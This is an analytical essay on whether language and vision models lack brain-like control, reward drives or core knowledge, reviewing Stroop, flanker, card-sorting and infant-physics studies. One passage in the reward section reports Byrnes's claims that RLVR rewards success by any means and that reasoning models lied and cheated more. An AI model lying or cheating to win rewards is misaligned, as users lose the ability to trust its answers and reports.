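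The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. Teker and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, named the ink colour correctly for 60% of incongruent images when asked a short question, but for only 31% when given a longer instruction that also told it to ignore the written word. Over a wider range of wordings, its accuracy varied from 24% to 97%. The architecture was the same every time, so a missing component can't be the whole reason for the low scores. Patel could fairly reply that a system with good control shouldn't need such careful wording.

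*What Color Is the Text?* (2025) makes the Stroop test harder by putting the question inside the image, next to the coloured word. The researchers conclude that multimodal models have not truly overcome the Stroop effect, and that better scores on ordinary colour tests may not reflect real executive control. But their design makes a perceptual explanation hard to rule out, because the same image encoder processes the question and the conflicting word together.

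### Tests that use only text

Researchers can avoid the image encoder by using text. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models, ranging from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published human data. In the Stroop test, a written colour label replaces the ink, and the model must give the label and ignore the word.

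The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent items to 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. Poor vision can't explain why the models answered incongruent items with the distracting word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

The table shows the increase in error rate caused by conflict in the Stroop and flanker tests, in percentage points. In the go/no-go test, the subject must respond only to one colour, and the table shows the percentage of times the subject responded when it should have held back.

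| Test | People | All 54 models | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | 5.1 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Flanker | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Go/no-go | 21.4 | 25.4 | 0 |

The larger models came much closer to people on the Stroop test. Across all models, the rate of answering with the distracting word was 33 percentage points higher than in people. In the nine larger models it was 9 points higher, and only four of them exceeded the human rate. But nine models is a small sample, and the trend with size across all models was not statistically reliable.

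Larger models didn't clearly do better on the flanker test. The average for all 54 models looks good partly because many did badly even on congruent rows, which left less accuracy to lose when there was conflict. Among the 18 models that beat chance on congruent rows, conflict raised the error rate by about 38 percentage points. None of the larger models made any go/no-go errors, but in people this test depends on timing. They have to stop a movement they have already begun to prepare, while a model can take as long as it needs.

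Nobody gave the text versions to people, so some of the differences may come from the change in format. Hou and colleagues also didn't test closed models such as GPT-5. They conclude that the gaps apply to the models they tested and are "not fixed properties of language models".

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, tested whether poor memory might be responsible. They gave six open models from 2024 a set of memory tasks and the letter version of the flanker task, with 30 variations of the prompts. The models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. Yet they got only 40–60% of incongruent flanker rows right, compared with 93–96% for people. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%. The models had the information and failed to use the right part of it, which is what one would expect from a system with plenty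 of storage and poor control.

Models nearly solved the flanker task when they could write out their reasoning step by step before answering. Accuracy on incongruent rows rose from 47.1% to 91% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 63.8% to 98.5% for a Qwen model with 32 billion. But this was very inefficient, because the models often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens for a decision that takes people less than half a second. They wrote just as much for congruent rows, where any letter gives the right answer.

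Reasoning helped much less with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the subject sorts cards by number, shape or colour and must work out the right rule from feedback. The rule changes without warning after 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults sort about 77% of the cards correctly. With instructions like those given to people, most of the models scored about 30%, roughly what they would get by picking one of the three rules at random each time. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, reached 53% when de Langis and colleagues also explained a strategy. Some reasoning models hit the 30,000-token limit before reaching an answer.

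The models' mistakes on the card task don't look much like the effects of a damaged control system. Patients with frontal damage typically learn the first rule and then keep using it after it has changed. The models rarely made this mistake, because they rarely learned a rule well enough to keep using it after it changed. They seem to have at least as much trouble learning from feedback over many turns as overriding a habit.

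On other text tests, models do perfectly. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) includes a counting version of the Stroop task, of the kind in which someone might see "two two two" and have to answer "three". Both models in the study, from the Qwen and Gemma families, got every item right. But perfect accuracy can hide interference. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured it by giving familiar words new meanings. A prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The preference for the right answer is

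S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. Interference is the drop in S compared with a prompt that gives the new meaning to a neutral word such as "class". In one example, S was 16.78 for the neutral word and 8.03 for "doctor", a drop of 8.75. The model was still about 3,000 times more likely to answer "forest" than "hospital", since e^8.03 is about 3,070. So the old meaning interfered strongly without coming close to winning.

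All 11 models in that study showed interference on average, and models with more parameters or instruction training showed less. In five small models, Wang also tested items that redefined a word as its opposite, copying internal activity from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one. This restored nearly all of the lost preference for the right answer. Copying activity from a different item also weakened the habitual answer, but it weakened the right answer far more. The models therefore needed to retain the new meaning as well as inhibit the habitual answer, which is the ability Patel thinks they lack.

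### Evidence that models can resolve conflict

People find it easier to name the colour of an incongruent word when the previous word was also incongruent, an effect psychologists call conflict adaptation. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) looked for this effect in 13 open models. Each image contained two coloured words, and the model had to name both colours in order. Twelve of the models gave the correct second colour a higher probability when the first word had also been incongruent. The exception was Qwen2.5 VL 72B, probably because the task was too easy for it. It named every colour correctly, but so did the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which did show the effect.

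This seems to contradict the claim that transformers can't increase control when interference rises, at least for two words. Hu suggests a less interesting explanation, that a conflict may simply make the task clearer. If the first word is "red" in red ink, the answer "red" fits both reading and colour naming. If it is "red" in blue ink, the answer "blue" fits only colour naming, so the model's own output indicates the task. The same explanation might account for the very low scores on Patel's mixed lists, where the congruent words don't indicate which task the model is doing. People have a related weakness, since they suffer more interference when most of the words on a list are congruent.

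Hu also searched one of the smaller models, InternVL 3.5 4B, for internal features, or patterns of activity, that might help resolve the conflict. One group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active on an incongruent second word when the first had also been incongruent. When Hu disabled (ablated) this group, errors on incongruent second words rose from 2.5% to 20.8% after an incongruent first word, and from 17.5% to 59.2% after a congruent one. Errors on congruent second words barely changed.

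These layers therefore contain something, learned in training, that helps the model name the ink colour when the word conflicts with it. It may not be specific to conflict, because the features were also active in many other contexts and had no clear meaning. Without them, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, so the ablation may have impaired its processing of the instruction.

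*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case that control can come from scale. The researchers tested 47 vision-language models on 4,410 tasks, including Stroop and flanker tasks and photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket with the word "skateboard" on it. Average accuracy fell from 85.2% on congruent items to 56.7% on incongruent ones. On the standard Stroop and flanker tasks, small models showed a large gap, but large models did about equally well on both. Since none of these models has a built-in control module, the researchers argue that control can emerge from ordinary training as models grow.

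Wang and colleagues found less encouraging results on harder, "squared" versions of the tasks, which add a second conflict. Small models performed at chance. Larger models beat chance on congruent items but fell below it on incongruent ones, so the distracting information was steering them to the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues compare this pattern to that of people who must respond within about 400 milliseconds, before they have had time to resolve the conflict, and they liken a larger model to a person with more time.

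The comparison is clever, but people resolve the conflict when they have more time, whereas the largest models in the study, with up to 110 billion parameters, did not. We can't tell from the curve whether even larger models would recover. Wang and colleagues also found that models of all sizes favoured text over objects in labelled photographs, and they suggest that fixing this imbalance will require changes to the architecture or training objective. This seems to conflict with their conclusion about scaling. Larger models may also differ in their training data, so the improvement on the standard tasks may not come from size alone.

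### From a failure to a missing component

Transformers differ widely in how well they do on Stroop tests, although one would expect them to fail in roughly the same way if the lack of a control component caused their failures. At 20 words, GPT-4o scored 22% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76%, and the two large Qwen models made no errors on Hu's two-word images. Without the component, a transformer could still need more training to do the task well, but that would not make control impossible to learn.

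Monkeys have the brain's gating loops and still do badly on a version of the Stroop task, so having a built-in control circuit doesn't guarantee success either. The task therefore doesn't neatly separate systems that have such a circuit from systems that don't.

Looking at where an error arises is a better way to find out whether it comes from the architecture. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, did this for the n-back task, in which the subject says whether the current letter matches the one *n* positions earlier. One explanation for models' errors is that softmax spreads attention too thinly to pick out the right letter. Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, had earlier suspected that self-attention limited models' working memory.

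In newer tests of 15 language models, however, the copies of self-attention that carry out the task mostly attended to the right letter even when the model missed a match. Sharpening the attention barely helped, but suppressing information about the identity of the other letters improved performance in nearly every case. So the models usually selected the right letter, and the other letters interfered when they used it. In tiny transformers that Gong trained from scratch, imprecise attention did limit a network with one attention layer, but adding a second layer of the same kind removed the limit. A researcher who had tested only the one-layer network might have wrongly concluded that transformers need a new kind of component.

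Results from models that reason in writing or use tools are harder to interpret. Patel argues that these methods avoid the task, as a person would by blurring their eyes so that they can't read the words. He is right if the aim is to measure how well the network itself can suppress reading. But premise 4 of the argument is about what general intelligence needs, and a system that reliably gets the right answer by writing notes to itself has a way of staying on task. It is unclear whether this works in general. Patel points out that errors in the base model can still spread through its reasoning, and written reasoning didn't always help in the card-sorting tests.

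None of these studies gave the Stroop task to the leading models of late 2026, so the collapse on long lists may already be out of date. Other recent tests, which measure overload more than the ability to resist a habit, suggest that competing demands still impair performance. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far models could count accurately while doing a second task. Claude Sonnet 5's range shrank by a third when it also had to follow a chain of pointers, although it followed the chain correctly every time. Extra text of similar length had little effect. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed no clear loss beyond what extra text caused. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a second task generally lowered accuracy in the five models tested, but so did scrambling the order of a problem's statements, which adds no competing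 task.

Even a perfect Stroop score wouldn't show that a model controls its behaviour as people do. GPT-5's program names the colours without having to suppress a tendency to read the words. A model might also have been trained on so many Stroop images that naming the ink colour has become its default response. If Patel is right that such learning is specific to one task, the model should fail again on an unfamiliar kind of conflict.

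The CogBattery results are weak evidence for his view. If models had one general control ability, their scores on the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tests should help predict one another. But when Hou and colleagues sorted the 13 tests into psychological categories such as control and working memory, these categories predicted the scores of new model families no better than many random groupings did. The evidence is weak because the tests' grouping wasn't reliably stronger in people than in models. A more direct test would be to train a model on long Stroop lists until it stops making mistakes, then give it a flanker task without further training.

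## Built-in rewards and drives

A rival view holds that the most important hardwiring is in what trains the brain's information-processing machinery, rather than in parts of that machinery such as attention circuits and working-memory gates. Adam Marblestone, who heads Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, defended this view in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI developers like simple loss functions, the formulas that score a network's output during training, such as the penalty for failing to predict the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced complicated ones, with different signals for different parts of the brain, switched on at different ages.

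### The learning and steering subsystems

Marblestone builds on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. The cortex and the other regions that do so form the learning subsystem, which Byrnes estimates makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its layout and learning rules are innate, but it starts with no useful content, so its early output may be little better than random twitching. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It runs reactions that have to work the first time, such as a mouse fleeing a swooping bird. It also sends the learning subsystem training signals, including rewards.

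On this theory, people and squirrels learn different things largely because their steering subsystems reward different things. The cortex runs much the same algorithm in both, but only squirrels find it rewarding to bury nuts. Byrnes gives an example from AI in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). AlphaZero gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing, and it learns to win at a superhuman level. If its programmers swapped the signs, the same program would learn to lose at a superhuman level.

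A reward for survival or reproduction would come too late to teach a young animal anything. Marblestone argues in his Asterisk essay that evolution therefore supplied intermediate rewards, for play and exploration as well as for food and warmth. He also thinks timing matters, and that the first couple of years of life are largely about reaching the point where a child can detect eye contact and communicate by language, and can therefore learn from other people.

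This would help with the genome's small size, because a reward rule can be very short. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a thousand such rules might need only a thousand lines of code. Marblestone also cites the large number of cell types in the steering subsystem, though a count can't show which of them produce rewards.

### From a skittering shape to a word

Rules this short can't refer to most of what people care about. Someone may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a famous scientist, but the genome contains no description of a scientist. It also can't specify a connection to the neurons that represent scientists, because which neurons those are depends on what the person has learned. Marblestone uses the example of a spider to explain how Byrnes thinks the brain solves this problem.

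1. Something small, dark and fast skitters towards a person. The superior colliculus detects it and the brainstem triggers a flinch. The innate rule covers only sights like this one.
2. The person's cortex meanwhile represents much more, including the spider and the kitchen it is in. A group of neurons that Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor receives this activity and learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex was doing just before.
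3. Later, somebody says "there's a spider on your back". The word activates the spider neurons, the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch, and the steering subsystem reacts even though its own senses have detected nothing.

The predictor could find the right neurons with a standard learning rule. Suppose its prediction is the sum of the weights of the active groups of neurons, and each of those weights then changes by a fifth of the error. All weights start at 0. The first time a spider appears in the kitchen, the prediction is 0 and the flinch counts as 1, so the weights for "spider" and "kitchen" both rise to 0.2. On the next visit there is no spider and no flinch, so the prediction of 0.2 is too high, and the weight for "kitchen" falls by a fifth of that error, to 0.16. After many visits of both kinds, the weight for "spider" approaches 1 and the weight for "kitchen" approaches 0. If the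 word activates the spider neurons at 60% of full strength, it produces a prediction of about 0.6.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, for reactions such as goosebumps, crying and laughter. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

Innate reactions to simple visual patterns have good experimental support. In 2013 Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister found that mice flee or freeze when a dark disc expands above them, and later experiments traced this response to the colliculus and nearby parts of the midbrain. The evidence for an innate human reaction to spiders is weaker. Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues reported in 2017 that six-month-old babies' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than of flowers, which suggests arousal but not necessarily fear.

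Brains can also learn to anticipate a reflex. A puff of air makes a rabbit blink, and if a tone always comes first, the rabbit learns to blink at the tone. In 1984 David McCormick and Richard Thompson found that damage to part of the cerebellum abolished the learned blink but left the reflex intact. The predictor and the reflex therefore depend on different circuits, as Byrnes's theory requires. But a tone is much simpler than the concept of a spider, and the experiment doesn't show whether the predictor learns from the blink, as Byrnes proposes, or from the puff that causes it.

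In 2001, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might get an electric shock when a certain coloured square appeared. Nobody received a shock, but after the verbal warning, the square increased activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and made the volunteers sweat more.

Researchers have observed something similar to each step, but the mechanism that joins them is conjecture. No experiment has followed a single predictor as it learned from an innate flinch, came to depend on neurons that represent a concept, and then responded to a word. The location of the predictors is also unsettled. Byrnes expects to find them mainly in the striatum and related structures, while Marblestone, in his spider example, places one in the amygdala.

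Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem sometimes follows the predictor's output and sometimes overrides it, using its own sensory input. If a prediction could always cause a flinch, every such flinch would confirm the prediction, and the fear would never fade.

Other animals provide some indirect support for Byrnes's theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain's centre for learned associations. This arrangement looks a lot like a set of separate predictors, each with its own training signal. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song, so a reward signal can depend on something the animal has learned. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Marblestone still calls the theory "far from validated in its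 details", and told Dwarkesh Patel that it is very speculative.

### The signals that train language models

In pretraining, a language model gets an error signal for every token. Developers then usually add rewards, which mostly come once per answer.

One kind of reward comes from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network, called a reward model, to their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the scores into a probability:

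P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. Once the scores fit people's choices well, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, often with a penalty for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour.

Developers don't need a model of people's preferences when a computer can check the answer. A program runs tests on a piece of code, or compares a mathematical answer with the correct one, and gives a reward if the code passes or the answer matches. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025) traces to the paper on the AI model Tulu 3.

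A single reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped. If a 1,000-token solution passes, the simplest method makes all 1,000 tokens more likely, including any wrong turns. A value function reduces this problem by estimating future reward at each point. If the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after one step, that step should get credit. Dopamine seems to carry a signal of this kind in the brain. OpenAI used a value function to train InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, so Marblestone is too sweeping in finding it "kind of crazy" that language models work without them. Some later methods do leave out the value function to save computation.

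The spider problem hardly arises for language models. The brain's steering subsystem has only crude senses, so the brain has to connect that subsystem's reactions to learned concepts. A reward model, by contrast, usually starts as a pretrained language model, which has already learned about spiders, rudeness and embarrassment. Developers can even write principles in ordinary language and have another model judge whether an answer follows them, as a reader of Byrnes's post on reward functions pointed out.

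A reward can depend only on what the judge detects. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. In practice the two are the same, because a lie that goes unnoticed can't trigger either one.

### Curiosity, company and a curriculum

Babies choose much of what they look at, but a language model doesn't choose its pretraining text. According to a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, being able to choose makes human learning more efficient, because people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes.

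Designers can reward curiosity. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI gave a game-playing program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare in that game that most earlier programs had made almost no progress. Byrnes thinks a general intelligence would need such a drive early in training, but could probably do without it later, once it had learned that seeking information helps it achieve other things. He also suspects that curiosity alone would be too undirected. A curious system might look for ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people, so it might also need a drive to attend to things like human speech.

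Pretraining has neither drive, but the choice of data partly substitutes for them. People wrote the text, mostly about things that interested them, and developers filter it further. This selection may be enough for learning what people already know, but it is less clear that it would be enough for deciding what to investigate next.

Language models also lack social drives, although rewards based on human preferences resemble a desire for approval. Animals have more specific social circuits. For example, Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice reunite. Byrnes doubts that general intelligence needs the instincts behind compassion and guilt, because some sociopaths seem to lack them and are still highly competent. This is reasonable evidence about those instincts, but it doesn't show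 that a child could become intelligent without any social drives, because sociopaths also grew up listening to speech and copying other people.

Developers train language models in stages, but the penalty normally stays the same throughout pretraining. In 2023 many entrants to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, tried presenting text in a more helpful order, mostly without success. Reordering the text doesn't change what the network is rewarded for, so it doesn't really test Marblestone's proposal.

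A computer model that Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published in 2012 starts with a simple detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The mover is often a hand, so the model learns to recognise hands from these events. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the model can then use hands to learn which way a person is looking. A crude built-in signal can lead to a fairly abstract concept without anyone labelling examples, but a system with much more data might not need the signal.

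The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* makes a different case for having many drives. It argues that animals can pursue goals over long periods because they balance several competing objectives, and that researchers don't yet understand how they do this. Language-model agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so some long projects don't require a large set of innate drives. But those agents usually get their goal from a person, while an animal has to decide for itself when to stop eating and look out for predators.

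### Do drives explain fast learning?

Marblestone thinks built-in training signals may help explain why people learn so much from so little data. Someone who hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens has processed about 100,000 times as much text.

Swapping the signs in AlphaZero's reward would change the program's goal, but would not obviously make it learn much faster or slower. Rewards can affect the speed of learning, for example by coming earlier or more often. But showing that drives determine what an animal wants does not show that they explain how quickly it learns about the world.

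Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that rewards teach the brain much about perception. In an older post, *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, he compares learning from a reward to improving an essay when all you hear is that it was bad. A prediction error, by contrast, can show in detail what was wrong. He was therefore pleased to learn that the basal ganglia, which are central to learning from reward, send signals to the frontal lobe but mostly not to the sensory areas of cortex. He later noted an exception in the inferotemporal cortex, which helps recognise objects. If sensory areas learn mainly by prediction, their training partly resembles a language model's.

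Driving is another of Byrnes's examples. He says a person can learn to drive with minimal instruction and a week of practice, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. One reader replied that rewards probably aren't the main reason for the difference. New drivers already have years of experience seeing and moving, and engineers have spent a century adapting cars and roads to human abilities. A blind person can't learn to drive safely on today's roads, even though their brain's rewards are no worse.

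Drives could still make learning more efficient by improving the data. A baby that prefers faces and voices will learn more about people in an hour than one that stares at the ceiling. Marblestone also considers an explanation that has little to do with drives, which is that any area of cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, while a language model learns to predict the next token from earlier ones. He admits that these questions are hard to separate, since nobody knows which learning algorithm the cortex uses. A fair test would train the same learner on the same experiences with and without the proposed signals.

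### Copying the products of drives

A language model might not need human drives if it can learn from text how people with those drives behave. For example, it can warn a hiker about spiders without having any circuit for flinching. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that pretraining teaches such behaviour in a way that has no equivalent in people. Someone who sees another person queuing for ice cream learns where to get it, but joins the queue only if they already want ice cream or want to be like that person. In pretraining, a network that sees a word in some context becomes more likely to produce that word in the same context, whether or not anything rewards it for imitation. According to Byrnes, the network also picks up human-like desires and habits, because they underlie the behaviour in the text.

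Byrnes attributes about 99% of language models' competent behaviour to pretraining and the rest to later training. He illustrates this with invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof, where the chance of a correct answer is 10^−50 before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on preferences, and 30% after RLVR. If the stages are compared by how many times they double the chance of success, pretraining doubles it about 156 times and the two later stages together about eight times, so pretraining accounts for 95% of the doublings on these numbers. But this percentage understates how much rewards matter, because the last few doublings turn a model that almost always fails into a useful one.

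The balance may also have changed since that post, in which Byrnes warned that his estimate might stop being true if developers scaled up RLVR. However, the topics of a 2026 *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* still include RLVR as a "thin layer". Byrnes expects more RLVR to weaken the good behaviour that models copied from people, because it rewards success however the model achieves it. As evidence, he cites heavy users' reports that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

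This is a serious problem for the four-premise argument when C is a human drive. General intelligence may need what the drive does, but a model can learn much of that from people's writing. The argument is stronger for drives that would lead a system to discover things nobody has written about.

### A missing reward or a missing learner

Missing rewards may not be a gap in architecture. The steering subsystem is a separate component of the brain, but a reward function is normally a program outside the network, so developers can change it without altering the network's layers. If a language model lacks curiosity, they can try adding a reward for it, but it is hard to know how to write one that works. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* takes human social instincts as evidence that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless, but he doesn't claim to know the general principle behind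 those reward functions.

The brain's rewards also keep training it throughout life, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. A new reward function wouldn't by itself make training continue after that point.

Byrnes thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that this is mainly because they lack the cortex's learning algorithm, which he considers the secret of human intelligence and which nobody has worked out. He expects a future "brain-like" AI to use a similar algorithm, along with some kind of reward function. So even Byrnes, the steering-subsystem theory's main author, doesn't think that adding human drives to a language model would be enough to produce superintelligence.

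Byrnes defends part of this view in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Suppose a network learns to imitate a game-playing program at every stage of that program's training, and developers then freeze the network's parameters. The network may copy how the program plays at any stage. But Byrnes doubts it could keep improving as the program does, because the program changes its own parameters over millions of steps and the frozen network can't. He thinks the same applies to a language model that imitates people, who may spend years building a new field.

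Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it couldn't build on them, because each concept depends on several others and the model would have to work them all out again, with the same fixed parameters, every time it produced a token. One reader objected that the model could write explanations to itself, so that its early layers could use what its later layers had worked out, and that training with rewards might teach it to do this well. Byrnes answered that these notes would only add to the textbooks, and that no textbook could explain the subject quickly enough.

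He also cited mathematicians' view that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. AI's record in mathematics has improved a great deal since he wrote that in March 2026. In a comment on one AI result, Byrnes objected that its developers had relied on Lean to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, whereas human mathematicians managed without a proof checker for centuries. This is a fair point about where the training signal comes from, but it doesn't make the proofs less new, and a developer can supply a checker without changing the model's architecture.

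Byrnes says his argument about imitation doesn't rule out language models reaching superintelligence, and he leaves open whether some further training method could let them keep learning. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he proposed it.

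## Built-in knowledge of objects and language

Attention circuits and working-memory gates can handle information about anything. Some nativists hold that evolution has also built in knowledge about particular subjects, for example that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. If C in the four-premise argument is knowledge of this kind, the argument becomes the nativist one that Buckner would resist.

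### What babies expect of objects

Elizabeth Spelke calls this inborn knowledge "core knowledge" and divides it into six systems, which deal with objects, places, number, geometric shapes, agents that pursue goals, and social partners. The object system represents things as solid bodies that hold together, move along unbroken paths and affect one another only on contact. In her view, later learning builds on these systems.

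Babies can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure how long babies look at events. The researchers show a baby the same event until the baby loses interest, and then show two new events. If babies reliably look longer at one of the new events, the researchers infer that babies expected it less.

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used this method with five-month-olds. The babies first watched a screen swing up from a table through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once they had lost interest, the researchers put a box in the screen's path. In one event the screen hid the box, stopped when it reached the box, and swung back. In the other the screen carried on until it lay flat, apparently passing through the box. The babies looked longer at the second event, even though it repeated the movement that had bored them. To find it surprising, a baby would have to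 represent the box as still there behind the screen and expect that two solid things can't occupy the same space. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had thought that children don't understand until well into their second year that hidden objects persist.

Critics offered the simpler explanation that babies like to watch movement, and a full swing contains more of it than an interrupted one. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues reported that babies looked longer at the full swing even with no box in the way. But Baillargeon had run the same check in 1987 and found no such preference. Total looking time is also a crude measure. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, cite experiments that tracked where babies looked, or how their pupils changed from moment to moment, and detected reactions that total looking time missed.

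Samet and Zaitchik (2017) argue in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that if the babies really did expect the box to stop the screen, empiricists must explain how they could have learned this. But a five-month-old has had more than 1,000 waking hours to watch objects. Spelke and others have found similar expectations at about two months, which leaves less time for learning but doesn't rule it out.

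### Chicks and vision transformers

Researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees, so chicks are a much better test. In experiments that Samet and Zaitchik describe, chicks spent their first day with a single object and nothing else to look at. On the second day, the object moved behind one of two screens. The chicks went to the screen that hid the object, although they had never seen one thing hide another.

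Justin Wood and colleagues, including Spelke, made the test harder in 2024. They raised chicks in a virtual world where objects teleported while out of sight. The chicks saw thousands of these events and no normal ones, yet they still searched as though hidden objects stay where they are. If they had learned what to expect from experience, they should have come to expect teleportation. The case that object permanence is hardwired is therefore very strong for chickens, but it is weaker for humans, since chicks have to fend for themselves almost at once and babies don't.

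Wood's laboratory has also compared chicks with transformers. In an earlier experiment, chicks raised with a single virtual object could recognise it from angles they had never seen. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine, recorded what a chick moving around in them would see, and trained vision transformers on those images alone. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The training used no labels and made the network's vectors more alike for images close together in time. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles, so they needed no more visual experience than the chicks did.

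The comparison slightly favours the networks, because the researchers used labelled examples to train a simple classifier to read out the networks' answers. It also tests object recognition rather than object permanence. Together with the teleportation experiment, it suggests that a single animal can have one ability that a general learner could learn from the animal's own experience and another that experience does not change.

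### Do multimodal models lack core knowledge?

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 230 models that accept images as well as text. Its 1,503 questions cover 12 abilities, ranging from those that children show early to those that come much later. In one task, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for two OpenAI models. The first four abilities in the table are among those the researchers class as early.

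| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects persist | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
| Physical intuition | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 |
| Judging what someone else can see | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 |
| Finding where one object ends and another begins | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Understanding what someone wants | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Using tools | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

Li and colleagues found that larger models were not much better at most of the early abilities. Seven of the nine improved significantly less with model size than the late abilities did, and scores for judging what someone else can see got worse. The researchers also altered the pictures in 45 questions so that the opposite answer became correct. In one of the originals, a bridge looks narrower in the distance only because of perspective. Some of the largest models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals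 but worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they were relying on familiar patterns.

These results support premise 2, and perhaps premise 3, but the abilities tested don't match core knowledge well. The researchers arranged them by Piaget's stages of development, and Piaget didn't think that knowledge of objects was innate. One of the "early" abilities is understanding that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount, which children typically don't master until around age seven. A model that fails such a question may lack something children learn.

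The models may also contain more knowledge than their scores reflect. Accuracy rose by more than 6% when the prompt explained which concept a question was about. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have the knowledge, but that it is spread so widely across the network that it is hard to retrieve. If so, building in more facts wouldn't necessarily help.

In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025), three of the same researchers say they think models can solve hard problems yet make mistakes when someone changes a small detail because they lack core knowledge, so their advanced skills don't rest on simpler ones. They argue that nothing in the transformer's design rules out core knowledge, and they propose generating huge numbers of training examples modelled on experiments with children. So they accept that scaling has failed to supply core knowledge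 so far, but not that it must be built in. Whether their remedy would count as scaling alone depends on whether scaling can include choosing what kind of data to add.

Newer models showed a similar weakness in a later test. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 388 visual puzzles that need very little language, such as following one line through a tangle. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. Models released since then have done better, and the tested models already differed widely. On puzzles about fine visual detail, Gemini scored 46% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 14%, a gap that is hard to explain by a component that all the models lack.

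### Learning physics from video

The models Li and colleagues tested learned mostly from text. A network that learns from video has a better chance of discovering how objects behave, and researchers can test it in almost the same way they test babies.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, did this with a network called V-JEPA. During training it sees a video with parts missing and predicts what belongs there. It doesn't predict the individual pixels, only a vector that summarises the missing part. In the test, the network sees the start of a video and predicts the rest. The distance between its prediction and what actually happens is its "surprise". The researchers use pairs of videos that match except that something impossible happens in one, such as a ball that rolls behind a barrier and never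 comes out. The score for a pair is

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

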